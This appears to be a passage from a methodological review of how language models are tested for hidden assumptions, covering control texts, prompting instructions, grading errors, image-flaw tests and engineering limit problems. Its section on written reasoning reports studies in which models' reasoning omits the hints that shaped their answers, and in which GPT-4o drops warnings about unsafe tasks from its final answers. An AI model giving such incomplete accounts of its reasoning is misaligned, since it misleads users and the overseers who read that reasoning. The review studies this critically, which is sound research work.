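Control text had a much larger effect in an earlier experiment on 14 models. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) based the four versions on HOB scenarios and took the control text, a neutral sentence of similar length, from a general list. It lowered accuracy for all 14 models, by about 7 percentage points on average.

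This matters because they measured recovery as the "salience-adjusted" gain, again by subtracting accuracy with the control text from accuracy with the constraint stated. ("Salience" here means how much the added text makes something stand out.) If E is accuracy with the constraint stated, C is accuracy with the control text and O is accuracy on the original question, the adjusted gain has two parts:

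E − C = (E − O) + (O − C)

The first part is the improvement over the original question. The second is the damage done by the control text.

| Model | Original (O) | Stated (E) | Control (C) | Adjusted gain (E − C) | Improvement (E − O) | Damage (O − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.792 | 0.926 | 0.632 | 0.294 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.771 | 0.932 | 0.667 | 0.265 | 0.161 | 0.104 |
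| GPT-5.4 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.723 | 0.215 | 0.116 | 0.099 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.886 | 0.923 | 0.833 | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.889 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.018 |

GPT-5.4's adjusted gain was 0.215, but stating the constraint improved its accuracy by only 0.116. The other 0.099 came from the control text lowering its accuracy. For Llama 4 Scout and Claude Opus 4.6, this drop was larger than the improvement from stating the constraint. Averaged over all 14 models, the drop made up about two-fifths of the adjusted gain.

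Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose only from 0.907 to 0.910 when the question stated the constraint, and the control text lowered it slightly. Li, Krishnan and Padman use this model to argue that added salience can entirely explain a large gain from a hint. These results don't support that argument, because the gain was very small and the control text would also have raised accuracy if salience were the explanation.

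The adjusted gain is the right measure only if the control text lowered accuracy for a reason that also applies to the stated constraint. If any added sentence distracts a model, the sentence stating the constraint did too, and its meaning had to offset that loss before accuracy could rise. Subtracting C then gives a fair estimate of what the meaning contributed. But if the neutral sentences lowered accuracy because they seemed out of place, the stated constraint would not have had the same problem, and the adjusted gain is too high.

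Other research gives reason to expect some harm. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant sentences placed before factual prompts weakened the model's support for the correct answer, whether or not their subject was close to the prompt's. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distracting material lowered reasoning models' accuracy more when it resembled the question.

CORE-100's control clauses, which Li and colleagues matched closely to the clauses stating the constraint, did much less harm than the neutral sentences. For GPT-5.4, the loss was 0.011 with the matched clauses and 0.099 with the neutral sentences. The second finding would lead us to expect the opposite, but the distractors in *Lost in the Noise* included whole documents and chat histories, so its result may not apply to a single clause. The two experiments on constraints also used different scenarios and scoring methods, and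 a language model graded the answers in the earlier one. The change of control text is therefore a plausible but unestablished reason for the smaller loss.

Another test in the earlier paper suggests that the choice of control text matters. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave six models a series of increasingly explicit hints and compared each hint with three kinds of control text. Accuracy rose with every step toward the full constraint, while accuracy with the control texts stayed within 0.04 of the original. GPT-5.4 was one of the six, so the same model lost about 0.10 with one set of control sentences and no more than 0.04 with another. A tester who writes only one control could get either result, so it would be better to try several and report the original accuracy beside them.

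## Prompts that help without stating the assumption

When a model answers correctly only after the question states the constraint, it's unclear whether the model already had the missing fact. A tester can avoid this problem by leaving the question unchanged and adding a general instruction, such as to list the conditions the goal requires. This instruction doesn't mention cars or car washes. If the model then writes that the car has to be at the car wash and recommends driving, it supplied that fact itself.

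This is stronger evidence of knowledge than recovery after a clarification, but the instruction could also help for other reasons. Asking for conditions hints that the user has overlooked one, so it may be leading, like Jo's follow-up challenge. It might also make the model more cautious about every question. A tester should therefore check whether the answer states the missing fact, and try the same instruction on the constraint-removed version.

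### A template against background facts

In the car wash experiment, Jo compared a general instruction with facts about the user. The instruction used STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a template job candidates often use to structure interview answers. Jo told the model to work out the actual situation, what needs to be accomplished, which action would accomplish it, and what the outcome would be. Jo asked the question 20 times under each of six conditions.

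| Text added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| The role and a user profile | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| The role and STAR | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| The role, STAR and the profile | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| All of these, plus other retrieved background | 20 of 20 (100%) |

One version of the study's abstract lists the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the full model identifier in Jo's follow-up is for that model.

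STAR corrected far more answers than the profile did, even though STAR did not mention the car and the profile said it was in the driveway. The model seems to have needed a reason to consider the purpose of the trip more than it needed the car's location. This is good evidence that it did not lack the concept.

The abstract reports an odds ratio of 13.22 alongside the rise from 0% to 85%, but the number actually compares STAR with the profile:

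(17 × 14) / (3 × 6) = 13.2

With STAR, 17 answers were right and 3 were wrong, while with the profile, 6 were right and 14 were wrong. A comparison with the condition that had no added text would give an infinite ratio, because that condition had no right answers.

It is less clear why STAR worked. Its third step has the model choose an action that accomplishes the task, which is close to asking whether walking would get the car washed. STAR also makes the model write several lines before it answers, which might help regardless of their content. Testing a template of the same length on other topics, such as cost and convenience, would separate these effects. Jo didn't try STAR on an errand for which walking is correct, so some of the gain could be a general shift toward driving.

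### The same template in a longer prompt

For *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo gave the same ten-line prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model recommended driving in all 20 trials of the first run and all 100 of the second. Jo's pattern-matching software found the hidden constraint in every answer, so this model could supply the missing fact.

Jo never asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so these results don't show that STAR helped it. Jo interprets the rise from 85% to 100% as a sign that better models make better use of the template, but the newer model might also have answered correctly without it.

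Jo then put the same four steps into the prompt of InterviewMate, an app that coaches people during job interviews. This prompt is more than 60 lines long and includes an instruction to answer as a job candidate. The model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one candidate's background filled in, and in 6 of 20 with another's. Neither background was related to washing a car.

According to Jo, the longer prompt makes the model give its conclusion before it reasons. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, with each piece influencing what follows, so an early "walk" could lead it to the wrong choice. In a separate manual test, the model began its answer with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through STAR, wrote that the car has to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving.

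That example only partly supports Jo's explanation, because the model reversed its early answer. It also seems unusual. In the scored trials, none of the 20 answers with the first background mentioned the constraint, and only 7 of the 20 with the second did. If the model had usually reasoned correctly but too late, the constraint should have appeared more often.

The full InterviewMate prompt includes instructions to "lead with specifics, not generalities" and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. It doesn't explicitly require the conclusion to come first. Because Jo changed the word limit, the job-candidate role and the number of instructions all at once, any of them could explain the failures.

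Whatever the cause, the model was right 100 times out of 100 with a short prompt but wrong every time with one version of the long prompt. So when a general instruction fails to correct an answer, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant fact.

### Scoring the prompts on both versions

Li and colleagues tested general instructions on questions with and without the hidden constraint. They began with HOB, their larger and less controlled benchmark, and asked three models to list the necessary conditions before answering. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly on all ten attempts.

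| Model | All questions | Original questions | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

With the instruction, Llama 4 Scout did worse on the original questions, which contain a hidden constraint, even though its overall score rose by 6.6 points. The whole improvement came from other questions, especially those with the constraint removed, so it isn't evidence that the instruction helps the model find hidden constraints.

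Li and colleagues then tried four instructions on CORE-100, whose paired questions differ in only one relevant fact. The first was to think step by step, the second was to list the necessary conditions, and the third was to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. The fourth, a counterfactual check, was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable and consider whether the answer would still achieve the goal.

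Selectivity is p_A − p_R, the difference between how often a model chooses the constraint-respecting option with and without the constraint, so an instruction changes it by

ΔS = Δp_A − Δp_R

If it makes a model more cautious on both versions to the same extent, the two changes cancel out.

| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Counterfactual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
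| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |

The first three instructions and four models gave 12 planned comparisons. Only one showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. The instruction to list conditions also raised R1's p_A, by 0.026, but it raised p_R more, by 0.036. A tester who used only the original questions would have counted that instruction as a success.

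Claude Opus 4.6 already answered every original question correctly, so the instructions could improve its selectivity only by making it less cautious when the constraint was removed. GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence constraints, but none of the four instructions raised its p_A by more than 0.004. It almost never corrected these errors, even when told to list the necessary conditions.

This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's gain of more than 10 points on HOB's original questions. The answer format may partly explain the difference. HOB let models answer freely, while CORE-100 made them choose one of two options, and a model that chooses immediately may not write the list. The scenarios and scoring also differed.

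The counterfactual check gave the worst result, although Li and colleagues had included it as a likely upper limit on what prompting could achieve. It barely changed R1's p_A but raised its p_R by 0.308, from about 0.12 to 0.43. R1 may have treated the imagined shortage as a real risk and chosen the safer option. The check had little effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

### A grading error

Li and colleagues also checked how well a language model would have graded the CORE-100 answers, compared with the program that scored them. They gave GPT-5.4 a sample of 120 answers to each of the four versions of the questions, and notes describing the hidden constraint.

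GPT-5.4's grades matched the program's for all 360 answers to the original, constraint-stated and control-text versions. For the constraint-removed version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong because the notes still described the constraint from the original question. A judge with such notes might read that the object is too heavy to carry and reject "carry it", even though the question is now about a lamp.

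When Li and colleagues left out these notes and gave GPT-5.4 instructions that worked for every version, it agreed with the program on all 480 answers. The error had come from what they told the judge, not from an inability to grade.

Judges can struggle with constraint-removed questions even when their notes are correct. On HOB, Qwen3-32B judged the answers using notes that indicated when the constraint had been removed. Two people graded a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 86.8% of the constraint-removed answers and the other on 74.7%, compared with at least 89% for every other version.

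### Much larger harm in the companion paper

In the companion paper, Li, Krishnan and Padman report far more harm from the same four kinds of instruction. Averaged across ten models, accuracy rose by 0.01 to 0.04 on the original questions, depending on the instruction, but fell by 0.42 to 0.48 on the constraint-removed questions. The table compares the drops under the first three instructions for the four models tested in both papers. Negative numbers mean accuracy improved.

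| Model | Drop in constraint-removed accuracy, companion paper | Same, CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 to 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.53 to 0.57 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.54 to 0.64 | −0.01 to 0.00 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman argue that the instructions make models mention the constraint whether or not it applies, which pushes them toward the cautious option. By their count, between 84% and 96% of answers mentioned it. The count is not reliable evidence that models can supply the missing fact themselves, because an answer qualified if it shared two content words with a description of the constraint. If that description said the car must be at the car wash, "walk to the car wash" would qualify.

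The grading is a more serious concern. A single judge, Qwen3-32B, graded all 208,000 answers in the companion paper. Li, Krishnan and Padman describe its instructions only as the extraction prompt from the HOB study, so it is unclear whether its notes on constraint-removed answers marked the constraint as gone, as on HOB, or still described it, as in the faulty CORE-100 test.

Without an added instruction, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.87 on constraint-removed questions. They should have scored close to zero if the notes were wrong for every answer. So the fault could explain the reported harm only if it affected the answers with added instructions and not the baseline answers. That is possible, since the two sets of answers were counted separately, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

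The HOB results make a grading problem more likely. HOB used the same judge model as the companion paper and similar scenarios. Llama 4 Scout's baseline average accuracy on constraint-removed questions was 51.9% on HOB and 50.5% in the companion paper. With the instruction to list conditions, its average accuracy fell to about 17% in the companion paper but was at least 58.2% on HOB, where it got that share of the questions right on all ten attempts.

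### More thinking time

In the companion paper, Li, Krishnan and Padman also tested whether models do better with more reasoning before they answer. They gave four models budgets of 256 to 16,384 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Accuracy changed fairly little on the original questions, but it fell sharply on the constraint-removed questions.

| Model | Baseline | 256 tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
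|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

They conclude that thinking makes models over-apply constraints and that the amount of thinking hardly matters. But the thinking budgets differed less than the table suggests. Claude's minimum was 1,024 tokens, so its first two columns used the same setting, and GPT-5.4 offered only low, medium and high effort.

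DeepSeek R1 had no budget setting and reasons before answering regardless of the budget requested, so its four budget runs should have matched its baseline apart from chance. Instead, its accuracy fell from 0.76 to below 0.21. More thinking can't explain that drop, so something else must have changed between the runs, and the grading is an obvious candidate. The published table also contains at least one error, because it gives Claude Opus 4.6 an accuracy of −0.02, and accuracy can't be negative.

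The grading fault found on CORE-100 would produce this pattern of nearly normal scores on the original questions and very low scores on the constraint-removed questions. It probably explains much of the difference between the two papers, but this is an inference. Li, Krishnan and Padman kept the models' full answers, so grading them again with instructions that don't mention a constraint would show whether this is right.

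## Asking the model about the assumption directly

Clarifications and general instructions both change the prompt, and the tester then has to infer from the new answer what went wrong with the old one. There are three more direct ways to find out what a model knew or took for granted:

- *A separate question.* In a new conversation, the tester asks whether a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. This checks whether the model has the fact, whereas a clarification may supply it.
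- *The written reasoning.* The tester reads what the model wrote on its way to "walk". This is evidence about the wrong answer itself, not about a second answer to a different question.
- *A chance to ask.* The tester tells the model that it may request more information. If it asks where the car is, it has treated the car's location as open, which recovery after a clarification can't show.

### Images with hidden flaws

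In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried all three methods on models that can process images. Their test, RUMS (Reasoning in Underspecified and Misspecified Scenarios), has 654 images, each with a request that seems ordinary until the model compares it with the image.

| Flaw | Items | Example | What the yes/no question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 142 | Wash the frying pan from the front burner (there is no pan) | Is the object present? |
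| Unclear reference | 82 | Turn off the computer and put it away (there are two laptops) | Could the request refer to several things? |
| Contradiction | 272 | Find the brand of a lipstick (the title says MAC, the product says Petansy) | Does the page contain a contradiction? |
| Impossible or unsafe task | 158 | Move a sofa through a doorway (the doorway is too narrow) | Is the task possible? |

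Yan and colleagues first gave each model only the image and the request, and counted a response as correct if it raised the problem. They then asked the yes/no question for that kind of flaw.

| Flaw | o3, request only | o3, yes/no question | GPT-4o, request only | GPT-4o, yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 28.2% | 96.5% | 44.4% | 90.1% |
| Unclear reference | 37.8% | 97.6% | 37.0% | 95.1% |
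| Contradiction | 25.4% | 75.4% | 32.4% | 28.7% |
| Impossible or unsafe task | 41.8% | 78.5% | 31.6% | 89.8% |
| Overall | 31.5% | 83.5% | 35.4% | 65.1% |

They conclude that the models can detect these flaws but often don't unless someone asks. Both models are now old, but the argument is common and would apply equally to newer models.

### One right answer for each kind of flaw

Every RUMS image has a flaw, so the right answer to each of the four yes/no questions should be the same for every image. The frying pan is always missing, and the page always contains a contradiction.

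The published counts support this. Yan and colleagues report 354 questions with one right answer and 300 with the other, and these totals match the sizes of the categories:

82 + 272 = 354 (unclear references and contradictions, where the answer is "yes")

142 + 158 = 300 (missing objects and impossible tasks, where the answer is "no")

No other grouping of whole categories gives these totals. Yan and colleagues list the 354 as "no" and the 300 as "yes", but the wording of the questions implies the reverse, so they probably swapped the labels by mistake.

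Always answering "yes" would score 354/654, or 54.1%, and always answering "no" would score 45.9%. Always giving the answer that implies a flaw would score 100% without using any image.

These baselines matter most for the smaller models. Phi-3.5-Vision's score of 61.2%, which Yan and colleagues cite as a sign of ability, is only seven points better than always saying "yes". Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.0%, worse than always saying "yes" or always saying "no". It answered 96.5% of the missing-object questions correctly but only 3.3% of the contradiction questions, so it said "no" to nearly all the questions in both categories.

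### Whether the skills exist

A fixed "yes" or "no" can't explain the results for o3 and GPT-4o, because both usually switched to the right answer when the question changed. Guessing can't explain o3's improvement either. If o3 knew the answer to a share k of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest, its score would be

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.835

which gives k = 0.67. That is still more than twice the share of flaws it raised when it had only the request.

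A model's tendency to agree that something is wrong is harder to rule out. One of the questions was "Is the referenced entity in the task actually present in the scene?", and the word "actually" encourages the answer "no". To test for this, Yan and colleagues could have asked the same question about a stove with a frying pan on it. Subtracting the rate of "no" when the pan is present from the rate when it is missing would measure selectivity, as the couch and lamp did for hidden constraints.

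GPT-4o did not claim a flaw every time it was asked directly. When the page contained a contradiction, it reported one in only 28.7% of cases, slightly less often than when it was given only the request. Perhaps looking for the lipstick's brand led it to read both names, while a general question about contradictions did not. Asking directly gave no evidence of a hidden ability to catch these contradictions, which make up more than two-fifths of the test. On the other three categories combined, asking directly raised its score from about 38% to 91%.

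Each question also gives away part of the reasoning by naming the kind of flaw to look for. A model may be able to check for a missing object when asked about one, but not think to check on its own. The high scores on missing objects are therefore better evidence that o3 and GPT-4o could see what was in the images than that they could work out what to check. Asking the same question for all four categories, such as whether anything in the image conflicts with the request, would give away less.

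Images without flaws would still be needed, because prompting a model to look for problems can cause new errors. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking poorly for false assumptions makes models worse at answering questions in general.

The separate question Wu and colleagues used for their impossible requests has similar problems. Every request was impossible, so "not feasible" was always the right answer. They also say they built the question from a one-sentence statement of the impossibility. If that sentence was "a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water", an example in their instructions for checking items, the question contained the fact it was supposed to test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses a feasibility-only question for beams and disks, where the model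 has to work out the limit.

### The faux pas test

An older experiment on theory of mind had the same problem of a single right answer, but the researchers noticed it and added the missing comparison. In 2023, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave GPT-4 stories in which someone accidentally says something hurtful (*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 2024). In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa arrives, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will buy new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

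GPT-4 did worse than people on this test, although it matched or beat them on the others. It recognized that the remark would hurt Jill, but it usually said the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Of 349 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only two said the speaker knew.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer that Lisa didn't know, it might have considered both possibilities without ranking them, or it might have ranked them but been too cautious to commit. So they asked GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. It answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation.

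Clarifying the story could not have shown this, because the story left out Lisa's ignorance, and stating it would have given away the answer. The new question instead asked which reading was more likely and left GPT-4 to work it out. This also fixed a fault in the original question. Because the story never says what Lisa knew, "It is unclear" is a defensible answer to whether she knew, but not to which possibility is more likely.

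However, "didn't know" was right for every story, so a model that always assumed the speaker didn't know would also get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues suspected that LLaMA2-70B, which had beaten people on the original test, was doing this. They wrote new versions of six stories, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither.

GPT-4's answers changed with the story in the expected directions. Of its 90 answers to each version, 42 were unsure for the neutral version, 6 when the remark suggested ignorance, and 17 when it suggested knowledge. LLaMA2-70B said "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance, but its answers didn't distinguish the neutral version from the one that suggested knowledge. It also reported an inappropriate remark in every story, including versions where most people saw none. Its near-perfect score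 on the original test was therefore probably due at least partly to a bias.

Six stories is a small sample, and these models are now several generations old. The design is still better than RUMS's for testing whether a direct question reveals an ability, because the right answer changes with the story.

### Letting the model ask

A direct question shows the model what to check. If the model can ask for information instead, it has to notice the gap itself. Yan and colleagues told models in one test that they could either ask a question or answer, and in another required them to ask a question first. The researchers gave credit for a question if it related to the flaw.

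| Model | Correct, request only | Asked when allowed | Correct when allowed to ask | Correct when required to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 13.8% | 32.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 52.4% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
| o4-mini | 34.7% | 27.1% | 35.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% | 94.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 91.1% | 80.3% | 66.9% |

o3's questions were relevant 98.9% of the time, but it rarely asked any. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that on incomplete mathematics problems, even models instructed to ask if necessary did so only about half the time.

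Like the yes/no questions, the scores of around 95% show that a model can find a flaw once the prompt implies that something is missing, but not that it noticed the flaw when it first answered. The model had to ask something, and each image has one obvious gap to ask about. With two laptops on the desk, for example, the natural question is "Which one?" The test also included no flawless requests, so it doesn't measure how often a model would ask a needless question, such as which laptop to turn off when there is only one.

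The scoring may also have been too generous. Another language model, o1-mini, graded the questions, and its published instructions include only the request and the model's question, not the image or a description of the flaw. o1-mini could therefore give credit for a vague question about the brand without being able to check whether the model had seen both names.

With the option to ask a question, InternVL2.5-8B got 80.3% of the 654 items right, or about 525. Only 382 items have no contradiction, so it must have got at least 143 of the 272 contradictory items right. But when Yan and colleagues asked it directly whether there was a contradiction, it answered yes for only about 3% of those 272. Either the model could detect far more contradictions than its yes/no answers showed, or the grader accepted questions that showed no awareness of the contradiction.

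Yan and colleagues compared the grader's judgments of o3's responses with people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement was 0.94 for ordinary responses but only 0.72 when o3 had to ask a question.

### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

Yan and colleagues told models to write their reasoning and final answer in separate sections, to see whether the models noticed flaws without reporting them. GPT-4o raised the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning sections but only 17.7% of its answers. For o3, the figures were 28.0% and 13.5%. The four smallest models showed almost no gap because they rarely raised the flaw in either section.

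Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to training that favors compliance with the user. That may be part of it, but o3's whole gap came from contradictions, and one of their examples suggests a simpler explanation. In its reasoning about the lipstick, o3 noted that the brand was MAC in the title but Petansy on every tube, and it answered "Petansy". That is a sensible answer to a request for the brand, and o3 reached it by considering the contradiction. The grading instructions counted it as a failure because the answer didn't mention the contradiction.

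GPT-4o may also have left warnings out of its answers because the format gave it a separate section for reasoning, where it could put its doubts instead. When it could reply freely, it raised 35.4% of the flaws, only slightly less than in its reasoning section. The impossible and unsafe tasks are better evidence that it dropped something important. For these tasks, GPT-4o raised the problem in 46.8% of its reasoning sections but only 26.6% of its answers, and a user who read only the answer could have tried something impossible or dangerous.

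### Whether written reasoning reveals the assumption

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning includes what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as the claim that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Models often don't acknowledge what influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also cites a keyword analysis from *Lie to Me* (2026), in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers. Someone who reads only the visible answer may therefore miss an influence that the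 model acknowledged in its reasoning.

However, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can reflect how a model reached its answer without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways an unmentioned hint could affect the answer, including changing how the model frames the question at the start or adding a slight bias at many steps. The short distance to the car wash could have the same kind of effect. The model would then make reasonable remarks about walking without saying where it assumed the car was.

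Models may also write some of their reasoning after settling on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated a model's preferred answer after each step of its reasoning. The preferred answer often kept changing at first, then suddenly became stable well before the reasoning ended, and the later steps didn't change that answer's probability. An assumption that first appears in those later steps can't have produced the answer.

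How much this matters depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall. On difficult science questions, the reasoning seemed to contribute more to the answer. The model backtracked or seemed to realize something almost only in responses where its internal activity also showed a large shift. If a model first argues for walking and then writes that the car has to come too, the change is probably genuine.

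*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a way to test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer, by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model wrote that the car was already at the car wash, a tester could replace that sentence with "the car is at home" and let the model continue. If it still recommended walking, the answer did not depend on that sentence. Perplexity's Sonar provided an accidental example when it gave the same argument for both driving and walking.

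A correlation between the reasoning and the answer is weaker evidence. In Li, Krishnan and Padman's experiments with general instructions, correct answers were 34 to 64 percentage points more common when the response mentioned the hidden constraint. But the mention may be a result of the choice rather than its cause, because a model that is about to recommend driving is likely to mention the car.

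Asking a model afterward what it assumed is even riskier. By then, its earlier answer is part of the conversation, and "I assumed the car was already there" is the most obvious way to make "walk" sound sensible. The model could write that even if it had answered "walk" only because the distance was short.

A tester can still use a reported assumption to make a prediction. If a model says it assumed the car was at the car wash, the tester can ask the question again in a new conversation, this time stating that the car is in the driveway. If the report was accurate, the model should now answer "drive".

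## Errors that remain after the assumptions are stated

A wrong answer after a clarification is evidence of a reasoning gap only if the tester has found everything the model could have read differently. This is hard with engineering problems, which rely on many unwritten conventions. An advantage they have over the car wash question is that a computer can calculate the physical limit of a design, so the tester knows exactly how far a request exceeds it.

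Shaoliang Yang and Jun Wang of Santa Clara University tested language models at such limits in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (October 2026). Some models gave full answers to impossible problems, but the researchers found that their questions had left two assumptions unstated. When they stated both, one model still accepted 15 of 20 impossible designs, although in 13 of those answers it also wrote that the design was impossible.

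### Loads past collapse

The first kind of problem is about a steel beam that rests on three supports, A, B and C, and carries a heavy load on each of its two spans. Under light loads, the beam bends and springs back. As the loads grow, the bending moment (the turning effect that bends the beam) reaches the plastic moment, the most that the steel can carry, at some point along the beam. The beam then turns at that point like a stiff hinge. Once enough hinges have formed, a span folds and can't carry any more load, which is called plastic collapse.

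The second kind is about a turbine disk. The faster it spins, the harder its rotation pulls it apart. The metal around the central hole yields first, and the damaged zone spreads outward until it reaches the rim at the burst speed.

Each problem gives a load or speed, d, and has a limit, c. Yang and Wang define the margin between them as

m = d/c − 1

For one beam, the loads could reach 1.701 times their basic values before collapse, but the loads in the problem were 2.211 times those values. The margin is 2.211/1.701 − 1 = 0.30, so the loads exceeded the limit by 30%. A negative margin means the design is possible.

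The beam problem asks for four quantities. Three of them, such as the load at which the first hinge forms, don't depend on d. The fourth is the bending moment that remains at B after the loads are raised to d and then removed. If d is above the limit, the beam collapses before the loads reach d, so there is no loaded state to return from and the fourth quantity has no valid value.

A model had to finish with one status for the whole problem, "solved" or "cannot solve". It counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. The prompt contained no warning that half of the problems were impossible.

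Both kinds of problem came from an earlier study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026). In that study, the stated load or speed alone was nearly enough to identify the impossible problems, because it was more extreme in the impossible problem in at least 94% of comparisons with a possible one. In the new problems, it was more extreme in between 48% and 57% of comparisons, which is close to chance.

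### Twelve models and their calculations

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible beams solved (of 20) | Possible designs wrongly rejected (of 38) | Calls without an answer (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
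| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 16 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest models rejected every impossible design. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected almost none of the impossible beams, though they solved nearly all the possible ones. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 impossible beams, but this is little evidence that it can tell the two kinds apart, because it also rejected most of the possible ones.

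Poor calculation does not explain the results for these three models. Yang and Wang separately asked each model for the limits of ten designs, without giving it a load or speed to judge. The median error was at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. Yet all three models accepted beams loaded 10% or 30% beyond collapse. They also accepted a larger share of the impossible beams than of the impossible disks, although Yang and Wang had chosen beams as the problem with the easier limit.

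These were separate calls about different designs, so they don't show what a model calculated when it accepted a particular beam. In another experiment, Opus 5 could run Python code, but it still accepted all 20 impossible beams and 8 of the 18 disks. In 22 of those 28 cases, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

### Two assumptions missing from the text

The beam's two spans have different cross-sections, which meet at B. The original problem specified this change but not which section determines the strength of the joint. The standard rule is that the hinge forms in the weaker section.

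The choice can decide whether a design is possible. In one problem, the beam is built into a wall at A, and the first span collapses when hinges have formed at A, under the load and at B. The load does work as it drops, and the hinges absorb work as they turn. Setting the two equal gives the collapse limit, λ:

λP = M(2/a + 1/b) + M_B/b

P is the basic load of 87 kN, and a and b are its distances from A and B (2.9 m and 4.8 m). M is the first span's plastic moment, 181.4 kN·m, and M_B is the plastic moment at B. If the weaker section governs, M_B is 158.0 kN·m and the limit on the load factor is 2.251. If the stronger one governs, M_B is 181.4 kN·m and the limit is 2.307. The load factor of 2.273 given in the problem is therefore possible only if the stronger section governs.

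Two separate programs had confirmed every limit, but both used the weaker section. Comparing their results could reveal a calculation error but not an assumption they shared.

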